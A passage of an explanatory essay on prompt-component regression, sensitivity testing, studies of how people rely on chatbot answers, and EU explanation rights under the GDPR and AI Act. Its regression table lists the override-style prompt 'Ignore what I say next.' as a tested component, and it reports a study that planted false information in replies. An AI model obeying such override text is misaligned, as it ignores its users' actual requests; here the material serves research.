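Someone designing a prompt needs to know which components help on average, across many versions of the prompt and many inputs. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* provides a method for averaging across versions, but not across inputs. The prompt designer lists the alternatives for each position in the prompt, runs every combination and fits a regression with a separate weight for each component.

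The demonstration uses the question "3+2=". Each prompt could start with one of seven texts or none, and could include any of ten worked examples, five of them wrong. These 17 components give $8 \times 2^{10} = 8{,}192$ possible prompts. A prompt's score is the probability that the model's next token is "5", divided by that probability for the bare question. A weight of +0.5 means that a component raises the probability, on average, by half of what it is for the bare question. The weights explained 72% of the variation in scores for Mistral-7B and 76% for GPT-OSS-20B.

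| Component | Mistral-7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Pretend you're a math expert." | +0.05 | −3.06 |
| "Ignore what I say next." | +0.07 | −2.93 |
| "To do addition, add the two numbers." | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| "To do addition, subtract the two numbers." | +0.13 | +0.07 |
| Correct example: 2+3=5 | +0.23 | +0.13 |
| Correct example: 0+1=1 | −0.03 | +0.54 |
| Wrong example: 1+3=2 | −0.45 | −0.75 |
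| Wrong example: 2+2=3 | −0.59 | −0.14 |

All five wrong examples lowered the score for both models, which fits the onion soup case. The effects of the instructions are much harder to guess. Telling the models to subtract when adding helped both slightly, but assigning an expert role, as is often advised, greatly lowered the score for GPT-OSS-20B. Averaged over all combinations of examples, its probability of continuing with "5" was about 71% without any instruction and 4% with the expert role.

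However, that drop may have little to do with the model's arithmetic. The score counts only the first token, so a reply that began "The answer is 5" would count as a failure. GPT-OSS-20B may simply have started its reply differently when the prompt sounded like a conversation. An author who uses this method should score the complete answer.

The average effects can also be far from the effect in a particular prompt. The bare question has a score of exactly 1 by definition, but the regression estimates 1.60 for Mistral and 3.32 for GPT-OSS. One way to reduce such errors is to add a term for each pair of components:

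$$v \approx b + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, x_i x_j$$

As before, $x_i$ marks whether component $i$ is present. The new weight $w_{ij}$ is the extra effect of having both $i$ and $j$. Among the pairs of wrong examples that the researchers' selection procedure kept, $w_{ij}$ was positive in 11 of 14 for Mistral and 7 of 9 for GPT-OSS. The two wrong examples in these pairs therefore usually did less damage together than the sum of their separate effects.

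The demonstration has only one test question, so it can't show which components would help with other sums, let alone with customer complaints. To design a support assistant, a prompt writer could take 40 past conversations and eight optional components, such as a role, a tone instruction and several worked examples. For each conversation, they would draw ten random combinations of components, run each once and mark the reply as a pass or a fail. The framework's paper recommends logistic regression for pass-or-fail results, which can also be collected from closed models.

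From these 400 runs, the author could estimate the average effect of every component to within about 10 percentage points. Testing the components one at a time would take 1,800 runs to reach the same precision. The author should then compare the effects in different kinds of conversation, because an instruction that helps with refunds may hurt with delivery questions. Finally, they should test the best combination against the current prompt on new conversations, since the regression only predicts that it will do well.

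### What prompt authors ask for

Liang and colleagues asked developers which questions come up when they change a prompt and where a tool would help. They drew up a list of 50 questions from interviews and observation, had 50 developers rate them, and checked which of the questions are addressed by 72 existing tools. The tools include OpenAI's and Anthropic's developer platforms as of October 2026.

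| Question | Comes up often | Tool would help | Any tool in the sample? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which part of the prompt might cause this behaviour? | 88% | 85% | Yes |
| Which part of my edit might cause this behaviour? | 67% | 90% | No |
| Which other parts of the prompt relate to this one? | 92% | 80% | No |
| How representative are my test examples? | 90% | 90% | No |
| Did the change make anything worse? | 78% | 87% | Yes |
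| What reason does the model give? | 29% | 73% | Yes |

Influence scores directly address the first question, which developers care about. But only two of the 72 tools help to locate a fault in the prompt's text, while 28 suggest or generate a better prompt, as the big developer platforms do with features such as one-click improvements. Such a rewrite may remove the fault, but the developer doesn't learn what caused it and may reintroduce it later. The sample leaves out Sequence Salience and PromptExp, so it undercounts the available tools, though the developers in the study did most of this work by hand anyway.

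An author can answer the second question without a special tool. If a new version of the prompt changed four sentences and broke a test case, they can make four copies of the new version, restore one old sentence in each, and see which copy passes. To answer the third question, they can run the four-prompt interaction check on the two parts they suspect.

### Missing information and adjustable controls

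Influence scores can rank only the text in the prompt. If a travel plan is bad because the user never mentioned a budget, a heatmap of the scores won't reveal the omission, but a checklist or a question from the model might.

*Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared short prompts such as "Plan a vacation in Europe" with two alternatives. In one, the user followed a checklist to add rules, context and an answer format. In the other, the model asked clarifying questions before it answered. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok each produced eight answers per condition. The average scores were 5.67 out of 8 for the short prompts, 6.67 with clarifying questions and 7.50 with the checklist. The checklist also led to the shortest exchanges, averaging 683 tokens, compared with 962 for the short prompts, because the models wrote less when the prompt specified what the user wanted.

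The size of these gains is uncertain, because the researchers scored the answers themselves and knew which prompt had produced each one. The short prompts were also extremely vague. One read "Generate code for user input", while its checklist version asked for a Python program that detects palindromes. The study supports the modest advice to state what you want, and suggests trying that before analyzing what influences the answers.

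Another approach lets users adjust the influence of a phrase directly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, present Malleable Prompting, which turns a phrase such as "funny" into a slider. At each step, the system calculates the probability of every possible next word with the phrase, $p_1$, and without it, $p_0$. With a single slider, it then generates text from

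$$\log p_\lambda = \log p_0 + \lambda\,(\log p_1 - \log p_0)$$

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. A slider value $\lambda$ of 0 removes the phrase's influence, 1 gives the ordinary output and higher values exaggerate it. If "funny" raises a word's probability from 1% to 3%, setting $\lambda$ to 2 raises it to about 9% before rescaling. The system also highlights the words in the output that each slider made more or less likely. All this requires the model's full probabilities, so the researchers used the open model Qwen3-8B.

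Twelve people used the sliders and an ordinary chat interface to reproduce target texts, each defined by four properties such as tone and format. On average, they achieved 3.61 of the four properties with the sliders and 3.31 with chat. They rated their understanding of the effects of their changes 6.25 out of 7 with the sliders and 3.25 with chat. The highlights may have contributed to this difference in understanding, but the study can't isolate their effect because the new interface also suggested preferences and displayed a map of earlier versions.

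### When editing and rerunning is enough

Eight of the twelve participants preferred ordinary prompting for simple, well-defined tasks. Four pointed out that deleting a phrase can have the same effect as switching it off with a control. Much prompt debugging can likewise be done by deleting text and rerunning the prompt. Neither Tenney and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues compared developers who had a heatmap with developers who could only edit and rerun, so their work provides no evidence that a heatmap leads to faster or better repairs.

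The best way to start debugging a half-page prompt is probably to read it carefully and test the part that seems most likely to be causing the problem. The menu prompt had only three worked examples, so deleting each in turn would have meant testing four prompts, including the original. Running each prompt ten times, for 40 runs in total, would probably have identified the onion soup as the cause without access to the model's internals.

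Scoring tools are more useful when a prompt is long and the author doesn't know which part is causing a fault, but even then a simple search may take fewer runs. Suppose a prompt has 40 worked examples and one of them causes a fault. The author removes half of them and reruns the failing case. If the fault persists, its cause is among the remaining 20; otherwise, it is among those removed. Repeating this with the half that contains the cause identifies the example in at most six rounds, or about 60 runs, compared with 410 for leave-one-out scoring. If the fault remains after the author corrects that example, another one is also causing it, and the author can repeat the search.

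## Deciding how far to rely on an answer

A prompt writer who finds a fault can edit the prompt and try again, but most people who ask a chatbot a question only have to decide whether to act on the answer. Researchers call accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones appropriate reliance. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance.

Let $a$ be the share of right answers that a person accepts and $b$ the share of wrong ones. If a fraction $p$ of the answers is right, the person judges correctly at a rate of

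$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

Suppose a new display raises the share of answers people accept by ten percentage points, for right and wrong answers alike. They are no better at telling the two apart. If half of the answers are right, their accuracy in judging answers stays the same, but if 90% are right, it rises by eight points. A display that only persuades can therefore look useful when researchers test it with a reliable model. Researchers need to report the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately, and a good display should widen the gap between them.

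People can trust a model less and still use it just as much, so lower trust isn't a success in itself either. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers edited scholarly text that a language model had written. One interface gave ordinary citations, while the other marked which of the model's claims had support in the source papers. With the second interface, participants trusted the model significantly less, but they didn't change significantly more of its text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues think the participants lacked the time and energy to act on their doubts.

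### What sensitivity says about correctness

If two versions of a question differ only in a detail that can't affect the right answer, and the model gives conflicting answers, at least one is wrong. In the problem about Grace and Alex, a stray remark about Alex's recorded weight changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622. A user who deleted the remark and asked again would have noticed the conflict without doing any arithmetic.

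For a yes-or-no question, repeated runs also show how often the model must be wrong. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rates of "yes" for the two versions, and $m$ their average. Across both versions,

$$\text{error rate} \ge \min(m,\ 1-m)$$

Suppose a user asks a model whether two medicines are safe together, and it answers yes in 90% of runs when the patient is called Anna but in 40% when she is called Maria. Across both versions, it answers yes in 65% of runs on average, so it is wrong in at least 35% of them, whichever answer is right. From Anna's version alone, the user could conclude only that it is wrong in at least 10% of runs.

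When changing a seemingly irrelevant detail produces a conflicting answer, the original may still be right, so the user should check it elsewhere rather than switch to the new one. The user also has to be sure that the detail is irrelevant, which can be hard in an unfamiliar subject. Grapefruit juice, for example, can raise the level of some cholesterol drugs in the blood, but someone taking them might not think it matters.

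If the model gives the same answer every time, the formula sets a minimum error rate of zero, but the answer can still be wrong every time. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, used a puzzle about three unrelated women. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest child in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. GPT-4 had to say which of them has an elder brother. The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten GPT-4 answers in the study began by naming Keira, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong woman.

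A consistent answer can still be wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses the term "self-consistent error" for a wrong answer whose meaning stays the same across 15 random samples and when the model always picks the most likely token. A misconception common in the training data could easily cause such an error. Consistency was no sign of quality in the gene-selection study either. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) treats consistency and agreement with reality as separate goals, which is sensible because a model that reversed every comparison would be perfectly consistent and always wrong.

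Stability can still be some evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a model gets 70% of a certain kind of question right, and a harmless rewording leaves 95% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones unchanged. An answer that survives the rewording is then right with a probability of

$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.95}{0.70 \times 0.95 + 0.30 \times 0.50} = 0.82$$

and one that changes was right with a probability of only 0.19. But if 90% of wrong answers survived the rewording, surviving it would raise the probability only from 70% to 71%. Users rarely know these rates, so they can use a sensitivity test to find answers that need checking, but not to excuse an important answer from being checked.

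### Explanations and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured how explanations and sources affect which answers people accept. The study asked 308 US adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each question came with a reply from a fictional model that was right half the time. Each reply included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Participants never learned whether they had answered correctly.

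| What the reply included | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This is because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible.

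Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues don't report that difference as significant, so the explanations may have persuaded people without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, and this difference was significant. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers.

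Only 119 of the 308 participants ever clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open one. Part of this gap may exist because more careful people click more. The links in the experiment were also real and relevant, which users can't take for granted with a chatbot.

Retrieved passages can make checking easier. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers that contained known errors. Those who saw retrieved passages did about as well as those who had the full document, and were faster. Those who saw explanations written by a language model also decided quickly, but they relied on the AI too much and were less accurate.

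Participants were more cautious when an explanation contradicted itself, but they usually still accepted the answer. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. For example, one included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by chance on three questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference.

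Conflicts between replies can have the same effect. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT's help. One of them noticed that ChatGPT had changed the year of Tesla's first car from 2008 to 2006, asked more questions and reached the right answer. But follow-up questions rarely changed participants' answers. When participants repeated the tasks and were encouraged to ask such questions, they gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, though their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

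Liu, Zhou and colleagues planted false information in a conversational model's replies to 77 people (*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, 2026). Those who relied most on the replies sometimes hesitated and asked a follow-up question, but then accepted the false information. Those who relied on them least began by reading the task carefully, and worked more independently after checking a reply. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that asking the same model again is a weak check unless the user compares its replies.

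### Confidence labels

A product could also display how confident the model is. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer to a question about caring for a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with no indicator or with one of five: a confidence label, the same label in a chat bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence. Participants rated how accurate the answer seemed, from 1 to 5.

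Among people who saw some indication of confidence, ratings averaged 3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones. The averages were the same for answers shown with high and low confidence, respectively. The researchers had chosen the confidence levels without regard to correctness, so the labels affected ratings about as much as correctness did while carrying no information about it.

Before participants learned whether the answer was right, trust was highest for the plain confidence labels and next highest for the source icons. These averages combine right and wrong answers, so higher trust doesn't count in favour of either indicator. The differences were also small, at most about 0.16 standard deviations for trust, and they disappeared once participants knew the truth. That is weak evidence about whether indicators are useful, because people don't need one after learning the answer.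 The experiment measured impressions of a screenshot and didn't test whether people would have acted on the advice.

Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users and found conflicting ideas about what "confidence" means. Some took it as the probability that the answer is right, and others as the share of the answer that is accurate or that comes from its source. One person assumed that a confident system had already checked its answer and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". A stability score could cause the same confusion. If an answer stays the same in 95% of runs, users could easily read "95% stable" as "95% likely to be right".

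### Arguments for and against an answer

If explanations supporting an answer mainly persuade people, arguments for and against it might make them more careful. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, May 2026) tested this on high school graduates, using hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

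There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The other four each saw the answer and one addition: the reasoning trace (what the model wrote before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. In the table, false trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy | False trust |
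| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They also write that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but in their own figures, false trust was highest with the answer alone and lower with every kind of explanation. They suggest that the answer-only group didn't know enough to judge an answer without help. But they assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups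 should have known about as much. If the explanations were what helped those groups, then the explanations were informative.

The figures for the reasoning trace don't fit the conclusion either. Compared with the answer alone, the trace raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. The gap between the two rates was 21.0 points with the trace, 20.8 with two-sided arguments and 6.2 with the answer alone. These figures don't show whether the trace was faithful, since an unfaithful trace could still contain a visible mistake.

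Two-sided arguments mainly made people more cautious than the trace did. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, which is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. The value of this caution also depends on how reliable the model is. If the same acceptance rates applied to a model that is right 90% of the time, people would judge 72% of answers correctly with the trace and 66% with two-sided arguments. Someone who accepted every answer would do better, at 90%, but would never catch an error.

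The study was meant to represent people who can't check the answer themselves. When participants said they didn't know how to solve a problem, they did slightly better with the trace (58.9% accuracy) than with two-sided arguments (56.7%), and worst with the answer alone (46.7%).

The study by Palod and colleagues offers weak evidence that explanations helped and almost none about which kind helped most, because its groups are too small. They give no tests or intervals with their figures. Acceptance of wrong answers fell from 54.2% to 46.9%, which is consistent with 52 and 45 acceptances out of 96. If the judgements are treated as independent, the 95% interval for this change runs from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 7. For the gain in accuracy from 53.8% to 60.4%, the interval runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 17. A study would need about 110 people per group to detect an accuracy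 gain of that size four times out of five, and probably more because judgements by the same person tend to be alike.

Users' ratings were a poor guide to how useful the explanations were. When participants said a trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they said it hadn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly.

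The two-sided arguments may also have been too generic. In the paper's example, the model solved an integral correctly, and the arguments against its answer list possible mistakes, such as getting a sign wrong, that the model didn't make. Such a list could encourage doubt about any answer. An argument that identified a real error would probably be more useful.

Other research gives little reason to think opposing arguments reliably help. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people who saw explanations comparing the AI's suggestion with an alternative accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who saw one-sided explanations. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an assistant that gives supporting arguments to users with low trust and counterarguments to users with high trust. Among users with low trust, underreliance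 fell from 65.1% to 44.4%. But supporting arguments could have this effect through persuasion alone, so the result doesn't show that these users became better at recognising right answers.

### Showing users how sensitive an answer is

Very few experiments have shown lay users what an answer depends on and measured whether they then relied on the answer more appropriately. The closest is *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in which 208 people considered eight claims that a language model had labelled true or false. Half of the labels were wrong. Participants could use the model's verdict or do more research.

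Everyone saw how certain the model was and could open the two documents behind its verdict. One group also saw an explanation of which parts of the evidence had most affected that certainty, a kind of sensitivity information. A second group saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw no explanation.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What affected the model's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
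| Why the model reached its verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the verdicts or how well they told right verdicts from wrong ones. All three groups told them apart fairly well, probably because they read the evidence. Participants reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much it helped.

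The study is also a weak test of sensitivity information, because the explanations were hard to follow. One claim was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model correctly called this false, but with only 31% certainty. According to the explanation, one reason for the low certainty was the phrase "will 'never generate' the energy invested", which came from a headline denying the claim. Some participants found such explanations confusing. The explanation also left out what the model would have answered without those words, which an ablation would show.

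Participants also used the verdict more often when the model's certainty was high (62.6%) than when it was low (46.5%). Warren and colleagues had balanced certainty across right and wrong verdicts, so being guided by the model's certainty did not help participants.

Swoopes and colleagues showed 19 people, almost all of them graduate students, a single GPT-4 answer to a question and, separately, two sets of ten answers, one of which had similar passages highlighted. The order varied between participants. Seeing ten answers made no significant difference to trust, though such a small study could easily miss one. In interviews, one participant took the similarity of the ten answers as a sign of reliability, while another took their differences as a sign that the model knew a lot. People may therefore become more trusting whether or not the answers agree.

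Other experiments are relevant but less direct:

- *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) showed lay users the words behind a classifier's verdict on whether a review was genuine, sometimes along with the case made by a second model that disagreed. According to the earlier research that Warren and colleagues review, highlighting influential words seems to do little to help people judge claims, and it can lead them to follow wrong advice.
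- *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations based on intervals, which describe ranges of input values rather than single edits. That suits numbers such as an income better than the wording of a prompt. Women relied on the AI significantly more often than men did, but more reliance isn't necessarily better.
- *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared ways of making people think before they accept an AI's plan and draft. Overreliance was highest in the group that used a "what if" exercise, and significantly higher than in the group that examined the plan's assumptions.

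Some evidence suggests that better displays could work. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation made the mistake easier to see, for example by highlighting where the AI's route crossed a wall. Two conflicting answers might make some errors just as obvious.

Conflicting answers can reveal some of an AI system's errors, which would be most valuable to users who never learn whether past answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. For the first four, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right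 persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two assistants as equally persuasive.

To find out whether they would help, an experiment could use questions that participants can't check themselves, with real answers from a current model. It would assign people at random to see one of the following:

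1. the answer alone
2. the answer with a sensitivity report, such as "Without your friend's opinion, the answer changed in 14 of 20 runs"
3. the answer with a similar report taken from a different question
4. the answer with sources they can open

The third group is necessary because seeing any technical report may make people more cautious. If the second and third groups make equally good judgements, the report's content didn't help. The reports should use sentences rather than coloured words, because Schuff and colleagues found that people's reading of coloured words also shifts with repeated exposure.

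The researchers should also calculate how accurate participants would have been if they had rejected every answer that changed. If this rule does well and the participants don't, the information was useful but they couldn't use it. If the rule does badly too, the information was of little use for those questions. To detect a fall in acceptance of wrong answers from 55% to 45%, the researchers would need about 390 judgements of wrong answers in each group, or roughly 100 people judging four each. They would need more people than that to allow for similar judgements by the same person.

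The researchers should include questions that get stable wrong answers about as often as such answers occur in ordinary use, and should report separately how often people accept them. Telling people that an answer never changed could make them more likely to accept the errors that sensitivity tests can't detect.

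## What these explanations contribute to public transparency

A chatbot user can at least decide whether to act on an answer, but a job applicant whose CV went through a language model has no such choice and may never see the output. Regulators care less about individual cases than about how the system treats thousands of people.

*AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Wortman Vaughan, 2023) defines transparency as enabling people to form an appropriate understanding of a model or system. The appropriate understanding depends on the person's goal, and someone generating a poem for fun may need very little. By this standard, an explanation is good if it helps people achieve their goals, regardless of how much it reveals about the model, and input-sensitivity tests serve some people much better than others.

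| Audience | What they want to know | What an input-sensitivity test contributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User of one answer | Should I act on this? | Finds some answers that need checking |
| Person affected by a decision | What would have changed the outcome, and can I contest it? | Answers the first half directly |
| Auditor or regulator | How does the system treat people in general? | Little from one test, more from many |

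These explanations best suit the person affected by a decision, but that person usually has no access to the system. European law gives them some right to demand an explanation from those who have access.

### A refused phone contract

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to obtain from an organisation "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The right applies at least to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. These include an automatic refusal of credit but not a chatbot's restaurant recommendation.

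In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this information has to include. A mobile operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The company told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score indicating very good credit. The assessment behind the refusal had apparently found the opposite, so the company's explanation, though perhaps plausible, wasn't faithful to that assessment.

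The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" makes something close to faithfulness a legal requirement. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so a company can't just send a complex formula or a description of every step. It also can't refuse to explain its system because the system is too complicated.

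The Court of Justice of the European Union then wrote that, for profiling like this, the Austrian court "could, inter alia, find that it is sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to give the woman a what-if answer, telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The Court was similarly cautious in its press release, writing that such an answer "could in particular be appropriate". So a what-if answer may be enough, but nobody has a right to that specific kind of answer, and the formal ruling at the end of the judgment doesn't mention it.

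The judgment also leaves people to take a company's explanation on trust, because the Court of Justice did not require companies to hand over the means of checking it. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the company to disclose its formula, the value it gave each item of the woman's data, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that the woman could check the explanation. A what-if answer would be easy to check by rerunning the assessment, but only for someone with access to it.

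### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and for deployers, the organisations that use them. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems. Annex III of the law lists many of these, including systems used in hiring, education and access to essential services. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the high-risk rules a few days before they were due to apply.

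| Article | Who informs whom | About what | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | Providers of high-risk systems inform deployers | How to interpret the output and use it properly | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| 50 | Providers and deployers inform the public | That they are dealing with AI, or that content is AI-made | 2 August 2026, with an extension to 2 December 2026 for marking content from existing systems |
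| 86 | Deployers inform people affected by a decision | The role of the AI and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 formally, 2 December 2027 in practice |

Article 50 is the only one of the three that already affects chatbot users. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, explains that the article requires providers to tell people they are talking to an AI system unless this is obvious. This notice is useful, but it doesn't show what an answer depends on. Article 13 could lead to better explanations, since the instructions for a high-risk system must describe any features that help explain its output, but those instructions go to the employer, not the applicant.

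Article 86 of the AI Act comes closest to giving people a right to know why a decision about them was made. According to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that makes a decision about them "on the basis of the output" of an Annex III system, other than a system for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

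Article 86 has two dates because the 2026 amendments postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but not the article itself. In the *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation on the original proposal, the European Commission explained that Article 86 could therefore apply without practical effect, because no system would yet count as high-risk. The adopted law has the same structure.

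Many applicants may have to wait beyond December 2027 for an explanation. The amended Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and have until August 2030 to comply. Read literally, the Act could allow an employer to keep using an unchanged 2027 hiring tool without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86.

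A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited impact because it covers only high-risk systems and is overshadowed by the GDPR right. Article 86 does apply only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. But it also covers partly automated decisions, which matters in hiring, where a recruiter often makes the final choice after seeing a model's recommendation.

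### An applicant asks about a career gap

Suppose an employer has a language model sort CVs into "interview" and "reject". An applicant with a two-year career gap is turned down and asks whether the gap changed the outcome. The employer runs the model 50 times on her original CV and 50 times on a version that extends her previous job to fill the gap. The model recommends an interview in 10 runs with the gap and in 35 without it.

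The employer could then tell her, "The system recommended an interview in 20% of runs with the gap and 70% without it." This explanation is short, easy to understand and specific to her. She learns that the gap mattered a great deal, with a 95% interval for the difference of 33 to 67 percentage points, without the employer revealing a formula or another applicant's data.

A credit formula gives the same result every time, so the company can say exactly whether a change would have reversed it. With random sampling, the applicant can't get an answer that definite. Let $r_1$ be the rate of interview recommendations with the gap and $r_2$ the higher rate without it. Among rejections of the original CV, the share that would have been interviews without the gap is somewhere between

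$$\frac{r_2-r_1}{1-r_1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{r_2}{1-r_1}\right)$$

Here that means between 62.5% and 87.5%. More runs would measure the two rates more precisely, but they wouldn't reduce the range to a single figure, because no run shows what the same random draws would have produced with the other CV. Still, if the measured rates are accurate, the gap more likely than not changed the outcome.

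The answer leaves out a good deal:

- The edit removed the gap but also added two years of experience, and the model may have responded to the experience.
- Another fact, such as a missing driving licence, might also have changed the outcome. She asked about only one.
- The model may have learned to mark down gaps in training, or the employer may have told it to in the prompt. She would probably want to know which.
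- The recruiter may have read her CV carefully or may have rejected everyone the model rejected. Article 86 requires the employer to explain this role, so the two percentages alone wouldn't satisfy it.

The employer also chooses the edit, so it could try several and report the one with the smallest effect. Casper, Kolt and colleagues warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that people can exploit black-box explanation methods to produce misleading explanations of harmful decisions. One safeguard would be to let the applicant choose the edit.

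A job applicant can't tell from her own result whether the system is unfair to a group. If women have more career gaps than men, a model that penalizes gaps could put women at a disadvantage even if it ignores gender. Somebody has to test many CVs to find that out.

### Pooling tests from many users

Together, people with ordinary access to a product can find patterns that none of them could find alone. For example, the single legal-advice prompt that Rauba and colleagues tested couldn't show whether some kinds of names get better advice.

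A larger set of cases can reveal such patterns. Gourabathina and colleagues, for example, found that GPT-4o scored 10 points lower on patient cases rewritten in a more colourful tone. A patient who writes colourfully sees only one reply and can't tell that a plainer message might have led to a better one. The same design would work for dialect if speakers of the dialect write the messages and someone checks that the facts haven't changed.

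Volunteers could run such a test without special access. Suppose 400 people each write a question about a dispute with a landlord and send it twice, once with a name from group A and once with a name from group B. They record whether each reply recommends seeing a lawyer.

| Result | Pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Same recommendation for both names | 310 |
| Lawyer recommended only for the name from group A | 60 |
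| Lawyer recommended only for the name from group B | 30 |

If the names made no difference, the 90 conflicting pairs should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 30 would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. The estimated effect is (60 − 30)/400, or 7.5 percentage points. Most of the volunteers would have seen no difference, and none of the other 90 could have told theirs from random variation.

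This test can easily give a false result if people report only what surprises them. Suppose that names have no effect and the conflicting pairs split 45 to 45. If everyone who sees the expected bias reports it, but only half of those who see the opposite do, the organisers receive about 45 reports of the expected bias and 22 of the opposite. That difference would look significant (p < 0.01). Volunteers should therefore register each pair before sending it and report every result.

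Volunteers should use several names for each group, randomise the order and switch off memory. One advantage over API testing is that they test the product people actually use, including its unseen system prompt.

### What providers would have to offer

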